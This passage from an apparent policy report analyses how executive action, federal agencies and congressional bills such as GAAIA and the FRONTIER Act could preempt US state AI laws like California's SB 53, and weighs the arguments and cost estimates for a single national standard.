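The broadband condition was also due on 11 March, but the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce office that runs BEAD, delayed it to review comments (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*). In June NTIA's head promised the guidance "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). On 3 September NTIA announced another round of construction grants from the leftover money but postponed its decision on other uses (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). States were still waiting on 30 September, when six senators, including two Republicans, wrote to demand an answer (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

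The delay has therefore hurt states whether or not they regulate AI, and some of the complaints come from the president's own party.

If the department imposes the condition, states will have good grounds to sue. In the leading case, *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld 5% of some highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, but it set limits on such conditions. Congress must state a condition clearly enough for states to know what they are accepting, and the condition must relate to the purpose of the money. It also must not pressure states so heavily that they have no real choice.

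The clear-statement requirement is the largest obstacle. Congress did not mention AI laws when it created BEAD, and the provisions the order cites concern how states apply for the money and what they may spend it on. The executive branch cannot add a condition about AI laws on its own. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that the first Trump administration could not withhold grants from San Francisco over its immigration policies, because Congress had not authorised the condition.

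The link between AI laws and broadband is also weak. The link was clear in *Dole* because young people who could drink legally in a neighbouring state would drive there to drink and then drive home. To address this, the order tells the department to explain how differing AI laws threaten broadband projects, but it is difficult to see how requiring a developer to publish a safety framework would stop anyone from laying cable.

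States would have more trouble showing that they had no choice. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), seven justices found it coercive for Congress to threaten states with the loss of all their Medicaid money, more than a tenth of an average state's budget, if they refused to expand the programme. The leftover BEAD money averages about $375 million for each of the 56 states and territories, and they would receive it only once. A large state could afford to refuse it, though states could still argue that the federal government had changed the terms after they joined BEAD.

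A funding condition can influence a state even when it is legally doubtful. BEAD already carries a condition about state laws outside AI. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) reported that California would have to stop enforcing its internet regulations for 14 years if it accepted a $1.42 billion construction grant. Advocacy groups urged the state to turn the money down. California took it but said it still wanted to enforce its rules on equal treatment of internet traffic and on phone companies' duty to serve everyone, according to *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026). A headline two days later read *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026). A similar condition on AI laws could lead to the same kind of standoff, with the state holding the money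 and both sides claiming to be right about the law.

### What the FCC and FTC can preempt

Federal regulations can preempt state law just as statutes can, but only if Congress has given the agency power over the subject. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers that power. The FCC had tried to make states use its method for depreciating telephone equipment, even when they set prices for local calls. The Court held that Congress had left those prices to the states.

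The order directed the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. As written, this part of the order most threatens SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which are mainly reporting and disclosure laws. But the FCC's 90-day deadline to start runs from the publication of the Commerce Department's list, so the missing list delayed this step too.

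The FCC would also struggle to show that it has the power to displace state AI laws. Congress gave it authority over communications by wire and radio. People use AI models over the internet, but they also bank over the internet, and the FCC does not regulate banking. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected the agency's attempt to ban state rules on equal treatment of internet traffic. The FCC had just given up its own authority to impose such rules, and the court held that it could not stop states from regulating where it had no power to regulate. Since 2024, courts have stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so the FCC would have to persuade judges that a communications law covers testing AI models for biological weapons risks.

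The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a better claim to authority, because it can act against deceptive conduct in most industries. The order required the FTC to explain when its ban on deception preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The FTC (2026) missed the March deadline and published a proposed statement on 1 July, after a 2–0 vote. The comment period closed on 31 July.

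*FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains the reasoning. AI companies have told customers, directly or by implication, that their systems are meant to give the most accurate and useful answer, so a company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal deceives them. If a state law requires this steering, it conflicts with the federal ban on deception, which overrides it.

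Suppose a developer sells software that ranks job applicants. To avoid liability under state law, the developer adjusts the rankings so they do not disadvantage older people. On the FTC's theory, the developer could be deceiving an employer who expected the "best" ranking.

However, the FTC accepts that a company can avoid the problem by telling customers clearly what its system aims to do. The developer could therefore obey both laws by adjusting the rankings and disclosing that it had done so. Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC could still call the state law an obstacle to federal purposes, because the law pushes developers towards changes that are hard to disclose fully. That would be a weak basis for overriding a state statute, especially when some justices want to abandon the obstacle doctrine.

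Twenty-one attorneys general, led by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), also disputed the proposal's premises. They argued that a model's outputs are not neutral, because developers shape them through the choice of training data and later adjustments, so correcting a bias can make a system more accurate. They also said that most customers expect a product to comply with the law. On preemption, they said that only Congress or a court can decide that the FTC's statute displaces state law, and the FTC concedes that the statute does not do so expressly. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argued that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC a judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough.

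The attorneys general are right that a policy statement cannot preempt anything by itself. It announces how an agency intends to use its powers, and a court would have to accept the agency's preemption theory in a case. The statement could still make companies fear a federal investigation for doing what a state requires. That risk is greatest for laws on discrimination, including Colorado's replacement act, which the FTC also criticises. It is small for the frontier laws, because they do not require a developer to change a truthful answer. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the FTC does not object to companies blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks.

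The White House has also pressured states without using any of these tools. Axios reported that the White House had contacted legislators in Republican states to seek changes to AI bills it disliked. This pressure requires no legal authority and gives states nothing to challenge in court, but it works best where state politicians already want to please the president. The three states with frontier AI laws all have Democratic governors and legislatures.

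## What has Congress tried, and which state laws would each bill strike down?

Members of Congress have tried repeatedly since May 2025 to displace state AI laws by statute, which would avoid the legal weaknesses of the president's executive order. None of the proposals had become law by early December 2026, and later ones have been narrower. The first would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law written for AI. A House bill from July 2026 would displace the three frontier laws and little else. Two proposals from November 2026 would let states keep stricter rules.

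### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans made the first attempt in section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill that passed the House by one vote on 22 May 2025. The section would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The definition of automated decision systems was broad enough to include ordinary statistical software, such as credit-scoring programs.

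The savings clause would have exempted three kinds of state law. States could still have enforced laws whose main purpose and effect was to make AI easier to deploy, as well as provisions that carried a criminal penalty. They could also have applied general laws, such as a ban on discrimination in lending, to AI in the same way as to other systems that did the same job. The moratorium would have blocked almost every state law described earlier, because those laws single out AI and rely on civil penalties.

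Republicans used a budget bill because it can pass the Senate with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to end debate. Each provision of a budget bill has to affect federal spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, made the ban a funding condition. States that took a share of $500 million in new broadband money would have had to suspend their AI laws.

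Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the ban would block state laws protecting children and musicians. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten it to five years and to exempt laws such as those on child safety and the use of a person's voice or image. But exempt laws still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so companies could have challenged them on that ground.

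Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) credits her with forcing the 1 July vote in which the Senate removed the moratorium, 99 to 1. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

Fewer senators opposed preemption than the lopsided result suggests. Even Cruz, who wrote the Senate version, voted to remove it after the deal collapsed.

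### The defence bill and the White House framework

In November 2025 House Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, and President Trump publicly supported the idea. The leaders never introduced a preemption clause, so no one can say which state laws it would have covered or for how long. State attorneys general and legislators from both parties objected, and the leaders gave up in early December. The president signed his executive order a few days later.

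That order required a legislative proposal, which the White House published on 20 March 2026. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* describes it as a framework of seven priorities on which Congress should act or refrain from acting. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, the proposal called on Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens".

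The framework, which set no time limit, would have barred states from regulating AI development. States would have kept their general laws, including those that protect children, and their control over zoning and their own use of AI.

The framework was a set of recommendations, not a bill. If Congress copied "undue burdens" into a statute, judges would have to weigh each state law's burdens against its benefits, much as they do under *Pike*, and companies would not know for years which laws were still valid.

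Blackburn had meanwhile written her own draft, usually known as the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. According to Loring's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), it would write the December order into law, create comprehensive federal rules, and preempt certain state AI laws. In her summary, Blackburn listed state rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models and most state rules on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of real people, as the laws to be preempted. Generally applicable law would have stayed in force.

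Blackburn had objected to a ban that put nothing in place of the state laws, but the draft shows that she did not oppose all preemption. Manatt thought the draft was unlikely to advance as written, but expected parts of it, such as those on liability and young people's safety, to reappear in narrower bills.

In March 2026, House Democrats led by Don Beyer of Virginia proposed the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal the December order and preempt no state laws. It would end the conditions on broadband money and the list of "onerous" laws, but the Justice Department could keep suing states. The bill has not passed.

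### What GAAIA would preempt

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAAIA. Roll Call reported that two more members from each party joined them. Bullock calls it a true compromise. Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, accepted new federal duties for developers, and Trahan, who had wanted more oversight of AI, accepted broad preemption.

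Under the draft, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* quotes this language and an exception for state laws that apply to activities "upon or after the deployment" of a model. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, adds that general laws and common-law remedies would survive and that the preemption would expire three years after enactment.

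"Development" means what a developer does to a model before deploying it, including choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts how a model behaves, for instance so that it refuses to discuss methods of suicide.

The draft would clearly reach most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and AISMA. Its effect on other laws depends on the phrase "specifically regulating", which courts could read in two ways. Bullock could not find the phrase in any existing preemption statute.

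Under a facial test, a judge checks whether the text of a state law regulates the preempted subject. Congress wrote such a test into the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, which displaces state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email. A state law against fraud does not mention email, so it still applies when the fraudster used email.

Under a functional test, the judge asks what a company would have to do to comply. The Supreme Court took this approach in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, and it argued that the ban regulated sales, not slaughterhouses. The Court disagreed because the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Otherwise, any state could have controlled slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in ways it disliked.

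Bullock expects courts to read GAAIA functionally, as they have read federal statutes on energy efficiency, air pollution and trucking. On this reading, GAAIA would preempt any law that a company can realistically obey only by changing how it develops a model, even if the law addresses deployment. Bullock thinks the draft would "almost certainly" preempt Texas's HB 149, California's AB 2013 on training data, Colorado's SB 189, and some California privacy rules on automated decisions. Laws on chatbots and children might also be preempted. For example, Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act applies to operators, but they may be unable to comply without changes to the model's training.

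Others read the clause more narrowly. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) treats the three frontier laws as the ones at risk and expects state laws on companion bots and other chatbots to survive. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also expects the greatest effect on the frontier laws, and says a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would be fairly easy to defend. It expresses less confidence about a law that requires changes to a model's training or testing before release.

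The narrower reading has some support in the draft. GAAIA already exempts general laws, so the word "specifically" would add little if it excluded only those. The meat statute also had no carve-out for what happens after an animal leaves the slaughterhouse, while GAAIA has one for what happens after a model's deployment. Trahan's office describes the preempted laws as those "specifically targeting" development, which suggests that the sponsors had a law's aim in mind as well as its effect. (A judge might give a summary little weight if the statute used a different word.)

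But courts could not read the carve-out completely literally. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a model, which is an activity "upon" deployment. If the carve-out preserved that requirement, GAAIA would not displace one of the main state duties that it copies into federal law.

*National Meat* supports an intermediate reading. The Court accepted that states may ban the slaughter of horses for food, because such a ban keeps horses out of slaughterhouses altogether rather than regulating how slaughterhouses operate. By the same reasoning, a state could bar companies from offering companion chatbots to children under 13, but could not specify how companies must train a chatbot that children use.

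Courts would probably assess each provision of a state law separately. Texas bans both developing and deploying AI systems for certain purposes, such as producing child sexual abuse material. GAAIA would displace the ban on developing such a system, but Texas could probably still punish a company that deployed one. Colorado requires employers to tell rejected applicants about an AI tool. That duty applies long after the tool's release, so it looks safe from preemption even if the developer's duties are not. Bullock's "almost certainly" therefore seems too strong for the Colorado law as a whole.

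AB 2013 is harder to classify. It concerns how a developer trained a system, which suggests preemption, but a company can comply by publishing a document without changing its training.

GAAIA would also block laws that states have not yet written. Bullock considers this more important than the bill's effect on current laws, because the frontier laws were meant as a foundation and states would probably have passed stricter ones between 2027 and 2029. States could start again once the three-year limit expired, but they would still have lost those years.

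### The FRONTIER Act

Bullock suggested that many opponents would drop their objections if the sponsors made the preemption "one-to-one", so that each federal duty displaced only state duties of the same kind. The same six sponsors largely did so on 23 July 2026, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the bill as part of the broader GAAIA framework. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees that day and lists no later action.

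Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bars states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: the disclosure of information about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how a developer manages that risk, and incident reports to governments.

The savings clause protects general laws that do not target AI developers. It also protects rules for companies and people that use AI, as long as those rules do not impose duties on developers for training, testing or release. Laws about harm to minors from AI are protected too, including rules on self-harm content, sexual content, age checks and parental controls. States could still decide how their own governments buy and use AI.

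*Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a second summary from the sponsors, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which became AISMA, as the laws the bill is meant to preempt. AB 2013 and the Colorado and Texas laws would survive because they do not deal with catastrophic risk. The whistleblower protections for employees in California and Illinois would most likely survive too, because they are not disclosure, audit or reporting duties on the developer.

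In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, who had concerns about GAAIA, praised the new bill's "narrower preemption". But the preemption in section 9 of the new bill has no expiry date, while GAAIA's would end after three years.

The word "new" could make it unclear whether the bill blocks SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new and that the bill blocks only later ones. The companies would reply that the bill bans enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, so it must cover laws that already exist. The sponsors' summary supports the companies, but a judge who relies only on the text might not consult it. Congress could settle the question by deleting "new".

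The incident-reporting area is also wider than the other two. The drafters tied disclosure and audits to catastrophic risk throughout, but defined incident reporting to include "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without that limit. If a state required chatbot developers to report suicides by their users, the clause on minors would protect the rule for users who were children. For adults, a developer could argue that the FRONTIER Act preempts the rule, and the state would have to reply that the heading mentions only "Frontier AI" and that the listed examples mostly concern disasters.

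The bill would also leave a gap of up to a year, because Section 9 has no delayed effective date but large developers would have that long to publish the federal framework. They might keep their current frameworks online in the meantime, but no law would require it.

The bill would exempt some companies that SB 53 requires to publish a framework. SB 53's requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The federal requirement would apply to those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, both measured over three years. A high-revenue developer that spent less than this on AI development would be exempt, and section 9 would stop California from requiring a framework from it. Few companies are likely to fit that description now, but more will if training costs fall. The bill also lets the Commerce Department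 raise these thresholds but not lower them.

The federal test does catch some companies that SB 53 misses, such as a heavily funded start-up with little to sell.

Section 9 also does not expressly preempt the strictest kind of state law. A law that ordered developers to install particular safeguards, or banned the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, would not require disclosure, an audit or an incident report. The text bars states from requiring certification or other approval before release, but that covers licensing, not an outright ban. Developers would argue that such a law was an obstacle to the federal scheme, and they might win. As written, the bill would expressly preempt milder state laws and leave courts to decide whether stricter ones are preempted too.

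### The Senate talks, the election and two proposals for a floor

In September 2026 Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senator Cruz were in talks with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, about a Senate framework. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote to Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. The signatories included Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. They asked for binding safety standards, independent evaluations and a federal floor that would still let states add their own rules. They wrote that Congress should not eliminate strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards".

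The November elections made a federal floor more likely by giving Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the result will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

Every bill that has not passed expires when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democrats will chair the committees that decide whether such a bill gets a hearing. They will also control the budget process, so Republicans cannot put a moratorium in a budget bill as they did in 2025.

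The president can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. A bill that broadly barred stricter state laws would have to get past Democratic committee chairs, and one that set a federal minimum and left SB 53 in force would need the signature of a president who has demanded preemption. A narrow trade like the FRONTIER Act remains possible, but Democrats can now ask for more in return.

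Two proposals on 19 November reflected the change, as both would let stricter state laws survive. Trahan proposed revisions to the FRONTIER Act, and Rep. Sara Jacobs' office announced the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs and Beyer are Democrats, and Celeste Maloy is a Republican from Utah. They released an outline, so the clause protecting state laws has not yet been tested as legal text.

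A floor needs careful drafting because it is sometimes hard to judge whether a state law is stricter. A 72-hour deadline for incident reports is stricter than a 15-day one. It is less clear whether New York's requirement for a framework "in detail" would be stricter than a federal framework with fewer topics and tougher minimum standards. The federal law on electronic payments lets the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau decide whether a state law gives consumers more protection. An AI bill could give that job to the Commerce Department, but the department would then have some power over which state laws survive.

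### One chatbot law under each approach

Suppose a state passes a law with three rules on chatbots and minors. The first requires the operator to remind users under 18 every hour that they are talking to a machine. The second fines the operator if its chatbot encourages a minor to commit suicide. The third requires developers to test whether any model intended for companion chatbots will have sexual conversations with minors, and forbids release if the model fails the test.

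The House version of the 2025 moratorium would have blocked all three rules for ten years because each regulates AI systems specifically, rather than treating AI like other products under a general law. The state could have saved a rule by attaching a criminal penalty, so the moratorium would have encouraged legislators to threaten executives with prosecution when a fine would have been enough. The five-year Senate compromise exempted child safety laws, but a company could still have argued that testing each model was an undue burden.

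GAAIA would leave the hourly reminder in force, since an operator can add it to an app without changing the model. It would preempt the testing rule for three years, because the draft's definition of development includes testing a model before deciding whether to release it.

Whether the rule on encouraging suicide survives could depend on which test a court applies. Under a facial test it survives, because it concerns what a chatbot tells a user after deployment. Under a functional test, the court would ask how an operator could comply. If a filter that checks each message before the user sees it works well enough, the operator does not need to change the model and the rule survives. If only retraining works, the operator would argue that the state is regulating development. The validity of a child safety law could then depend on expert evidence about filters, and could change as filters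 improve.

The FRONTIER Act would leave all three rules in force, because its savings clause names laws that protect minors from harm through the use of AI. The companies could best challenge the testing rule, which applies before any child uses the model. But the clause covers requirements that address sexual content and does not limit them to operators.

A federal floor would also leave all three in place unless a company could not obey both sets of rules. If Congress required a reminder every three hours, the operator would satisfy both laws by giving one every hour.

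The table applies the same analysis to the main state laws.

| State law | 2025 moratorium (House text) | GAAIA | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and AISMA | Blocked for ten years | Mostly preempted for three years | Mostly preempted, with no end date | Survive where stricter |
| California AB 2013 (training data) | Blocked | Probably preempted | Survives | Survives |
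| Colorado SB 189 (automated decisions) | Blocked | Duties on developers at risk; duties on employers and other users probably survive | Survives | Survives |
| Texas HB 149 (banned uses) | Blocked | Bans on developing preempted; bans on deploying probably survive | Survives | Survives |
| Laws on chatbots and minors | Blocked, except criminal provisions | Depends on the rule | Survive | Survive |

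### Would codifying CAISI preempt state law by itself?

Congress could also give CAISI its own statute without mentioning state law. If CAISI's standards stayed voluntary, courts would almost certainly reject the argument that the statute displaced SB 53 by assigning the subject to a federal body.

The closest precedent is *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the boating case mentioned earlier. Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a motorboat, and its propeller killed her. Her husband sued Mercury Marine, the engine's maker, under Illinois law for selling the engine without a propeller guard. The Coast Guard had the power to require guards on such boats but, after studying the question, decided in 1990 not to. Mercury Marine argued that this decision and the federal boating statute as a whole prevented states from imposing liability.

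The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The Coast Guard had found too little evidence to justify a nationwide rule, but it had not concluded that boats should go without guards. The Court held that it was "quite wrong" to treat the decision as a federal ban on state rules. It also found that the statute did not occupy the whole field of boat safety, because the statute allowed the Coast Guard to issue regulations but did not require them to cover every aspect of the subject.

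A codified CAISI with only voluntary standards would have an even weaker claim to displace state law than the Coast Guard, which had the power to issue a binding rule that CAISI would lack, and chose not to use it. A developer can follow CAISI's testing guidelines and also publish the framework that California requires, so the two do not conflict.

*Geier*, the airbag case, limits this argument because the federal rule there was binding and deliberately gave carmakers a choice. If Congress let CAISI make binding rules, and CAISI deliberately let developers choose among several testing methods, a state law requiring one of those methods might be invalid.

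Section 102 of GAAIA would put CAISI into statute, and section 121 would preempt state laws. Congress could enact section 102 without section 121, and CAISI's voluntary guidelines would then apply alongside SB 53. But the draft would also have CAISI license auditors under binding rules, which could still conflict with a state's audit requirements.

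## Should one federal standard replace state AI laws?

Congress could pass a federal AI law and still let states enforce their own, but supporters of a single national standard want the federal law to replace state laws. They argue that differing state laws are expensive to follow, that one large state can end up regulating the whole country, that national security is a federal responsibility, and that the federal government has more expertise than any state. Most of these are good arguments for passing a federal law but weaker arguments for removing state ones.

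### The case for a single standard

A company that sells an AI product nationwide has to learn each state's rules, adapt the product, and keep records proving it complied. Large companies can do this more easily than small ones. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), an opinion article, argues that state laws therefore give large technology companies an advantage over startups that might compete with them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in such startups. Its *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* adds that some state bills would impose significant costs on out-of-state developers, often without a clear benefit within the state.

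The argument that state laws burden startups does not work against the three frontier laws, because most of their duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It works better against California's AB 2013 on training data, which also covers small developers, and against rules on hiring software or chatbots, which apply to many ordinary businesses. But a16z would let states keep policing harmful uses of AI, so its plan could keep many of the rules that cost small companies the most.

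Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, complain that one state can regulate the whole nation because companies operating nationwide are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws". The frontier laws do work this way. A developer in Texas has to publish a safety framework because California requires one, even though Texans had no vote on California's law.

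Texans have no say in California's rule, which is a democratic problem, but Congress can overrule California whenever it agrees on a rule of its own. If Congress blocks California's rule without replacing it, Texans still have no say, and developers decide for themselves.

The federal government has national security resources that no state can copy. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), mentions classified intelligence, experts in defending against biological and chemical weapons, and secure computers. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states should not manage significant national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews.

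That argument is convincing for some kinds of testing. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a biological weapon, a tester has to know which details matter, and the federal government keeps some of those details secret. But none of the three frontier laws requires state officials to test models.

The federal government has also handled its own part badly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock writes that the government seemed to have been caught by surprise and had to improvise with legal powers designed for other purposes. A federal statute could have helped, but removing SB 53 would have made no difference.

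Bullock makes the best argument about expertise, which is that AI may create serious national security problems within ten years, possibly within two, and only the federal government has the staff, money and legal authority to carry out the complex regulation they would require. An agency can't learn to do this in a few months, so Congress should start building one now. A federal agency could also do routine work better than the states. Under GAAIA, for example, the Commerce Department could set a "minimum quality" for safety frameworks, which would deal with companies that publish vague ones.

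None of this requires preemption, because an agency can hire experts and write rules while SB 53 stays in force. Bullock also doubts that the department would make AI safety a priority, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally sounded sceptical of it. Preemption matters to this argument mainly as a political concession in exchange for federal rules, and Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept that trade. Bullock thinks GAAIA contains the best federal framework so far, but that preemption was too large a concession and the draft would do more harm than good as written.

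### What do differing state laws cost?

Two lobby groups published large estimates in November 2025, while House leaders were trying to add preemption to the defence bill.

The Chamber produced the first estimate itself. Crenshaw and Richards started from a study in which the Common Sense Institute, a research group, projected that Colorado's 2024 act on automated decisions would reduce the state's employment by 40,000 jobs and its output by $7 billion by 2030. The Chamber then used a commercial model of the economy to estimate the effect of applying the same requirements nationwide. If the requirements slowed small businesses' investment in AI by 0.17%, the country could lose 92,000 jobs. If they also lowered productivity by 1%, as the institute projected for Colorado, it could lose up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030.

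This is an estimate of what a strict law costs. It doesn't measure the cost of differences between states, because the Chamber's scenario has none. A federal law with the same content would cost just as much. The largest figures also depend on the 1% fall in productivity, which nobody can check against experience because Colorado replaced the act before it took effect.

The other estimate is much larger. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), from the research centre of a technology industry association, claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Of this, $39 billion would come from cheaper contractors, assuming that uniform rules would increase their use of AI by 20%. The remaining $561 billion would be extra tax revenue. CCIA took Penn Wharton's forecast that AI will raise US GDP by 1.5% by 2035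 and multiplied the extra GDP by 17.3%, the share that the government usually collects.

CCIA therefore credited all of AI's forecast growth to preemption. That would be wrong unless AI added nothing to the economy while states could regulate it, but CCIA predicts only that adoption would slow "significantly". If state laws prevented a tenth of AI's forecast growth, the same method would credit preemption with about $56 billion in tax revenue over the decade. CCIA gives no evidence for that share or any other.

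CCIA also expects each state to pass two or three AI laws a year, and each of those laws to conflict with a law in at least one other state. Many of the laws passed so far could not conflict in this way, because they restrict deepfakes, set up study groups or bind only public bodies.

Estimates for individual rules are more careful. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reviews an official assessment that California commissioned for its new privacy rules. The assessment estimated that a business would spend 120 hours on risk assessment in the first year, at a cost of about $6,800. Rules on automated decisions would take another 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time, or roughly $22,000 to $33,000. Costs in later years would be 15% to 30% of those in the first. Rinehart thinks the true costs are higher, partly because many small businesses would have to hire outside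 specialists.

These sums matter to a small business, but they too are the cost of complying with one state's rules. A business could reuse most of that work in a second state with the same rules, but might have to start again if the second state required a different kind of assessment. A single standard would save the extra cost of differing rules, which none of the three sources measures.

For frontier developers, the closest comparison is a rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. It would have required quarterly reports from companies with very powerful models or computing clusters. The department expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one person's work.

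Industry groups called this estimate far too low, and Rinehart warns that officials often base such estimates on little more than personal judgement. The highest figure Rinehart quotes is $815,500 a year, from the head of a cryptocurrency payments company. Even that would be less than 0.2% of revenue for any company that SB 53 requires to publish a framework.

Complying with all three frontier laws also costs little more than complying with one. Bullock calls their transparency duties "substantially identical". *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine sets of rules for frontier AI, including state bills, the EU's code of practice and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine call for a published safety framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The three state laws differ mainly in their incident-reporting deadlines and in Illinois's audit requirement,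 and a company can comply with all three. OpenAI, which is subject to all of them, describes the states' approaches as "harmonized" in its blueprint.

The cost argument is stronger as a prediction. Lehane warns of "policy creep", in which states keep adding provisions until their laws no longer match. Michigan and Massachusetts have frontier bills of their own, and New York's new office can write rules. If ten states each required a different safety test before a model's release, developers could face long delays. None of the three laws requires anything like this, so Congress would be accepting the drawbacks of preemption to prevent a burden that might arise later.

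### The case for leaving states free

States have passed AI laws while Congress has argued about them. In *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off* (New York State Senate), a state senator objected that the 2025 moratorium would have stopped states from acting "even in the absence of any federal standards". The senator wrote that states could not have addressed harms such as discriminatory lending and invasive surveillance at work.

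Supporters of preemption reply that a short pause would give Congress time to write a better law. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asks for a targeted and temporary ban on certain state laws "while a durable national framework is developed". But the pause would make a framework less likely. Developers currently have a reason to want a federal law, because it could replace the state ones. If the state laws were already blocked, developers could get uniformity by making sure that Congress did nothing.

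OpenAI's history gives this some support. In March 2025 the company asked the Trump administration to preempt state laws that risked "bogging down innovation", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). By September 2026, after three states had passed frontier AI laws, it was asking for mandatory national safety rules. State pressure can't be the whole explanation, though. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane says OpenAI now supports bills it had not previously backed because of a recent jump in AI capabilities.

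States can also try different rules and learn from the results. CSIS found that the most demanding proposals have mostly failed, while milder ones, closer to what companies already did, became law. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes that requirement. New York and California both considered mandatory outside evaluation in 2025 but removed it from their final texts. Illinois adopted mandatory audits a year later, so Congress can see how they work before copying them.

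The experiments also affect people in other states, however. A new speed limit applies only to people driving in the state that sets it, but if a state makes developers change how they train a model, every user in the country gets the changed model, and there is no unaffected group to compare them with. Failed experiments can also burden companies. Colorado changed course before its 2024 act took effect, but only after companies had spent two years unsure what they would have to do. The case for experiments is good for disclosure and audits, which a state can require without affecting the product, but weaker for rules about the model itself.

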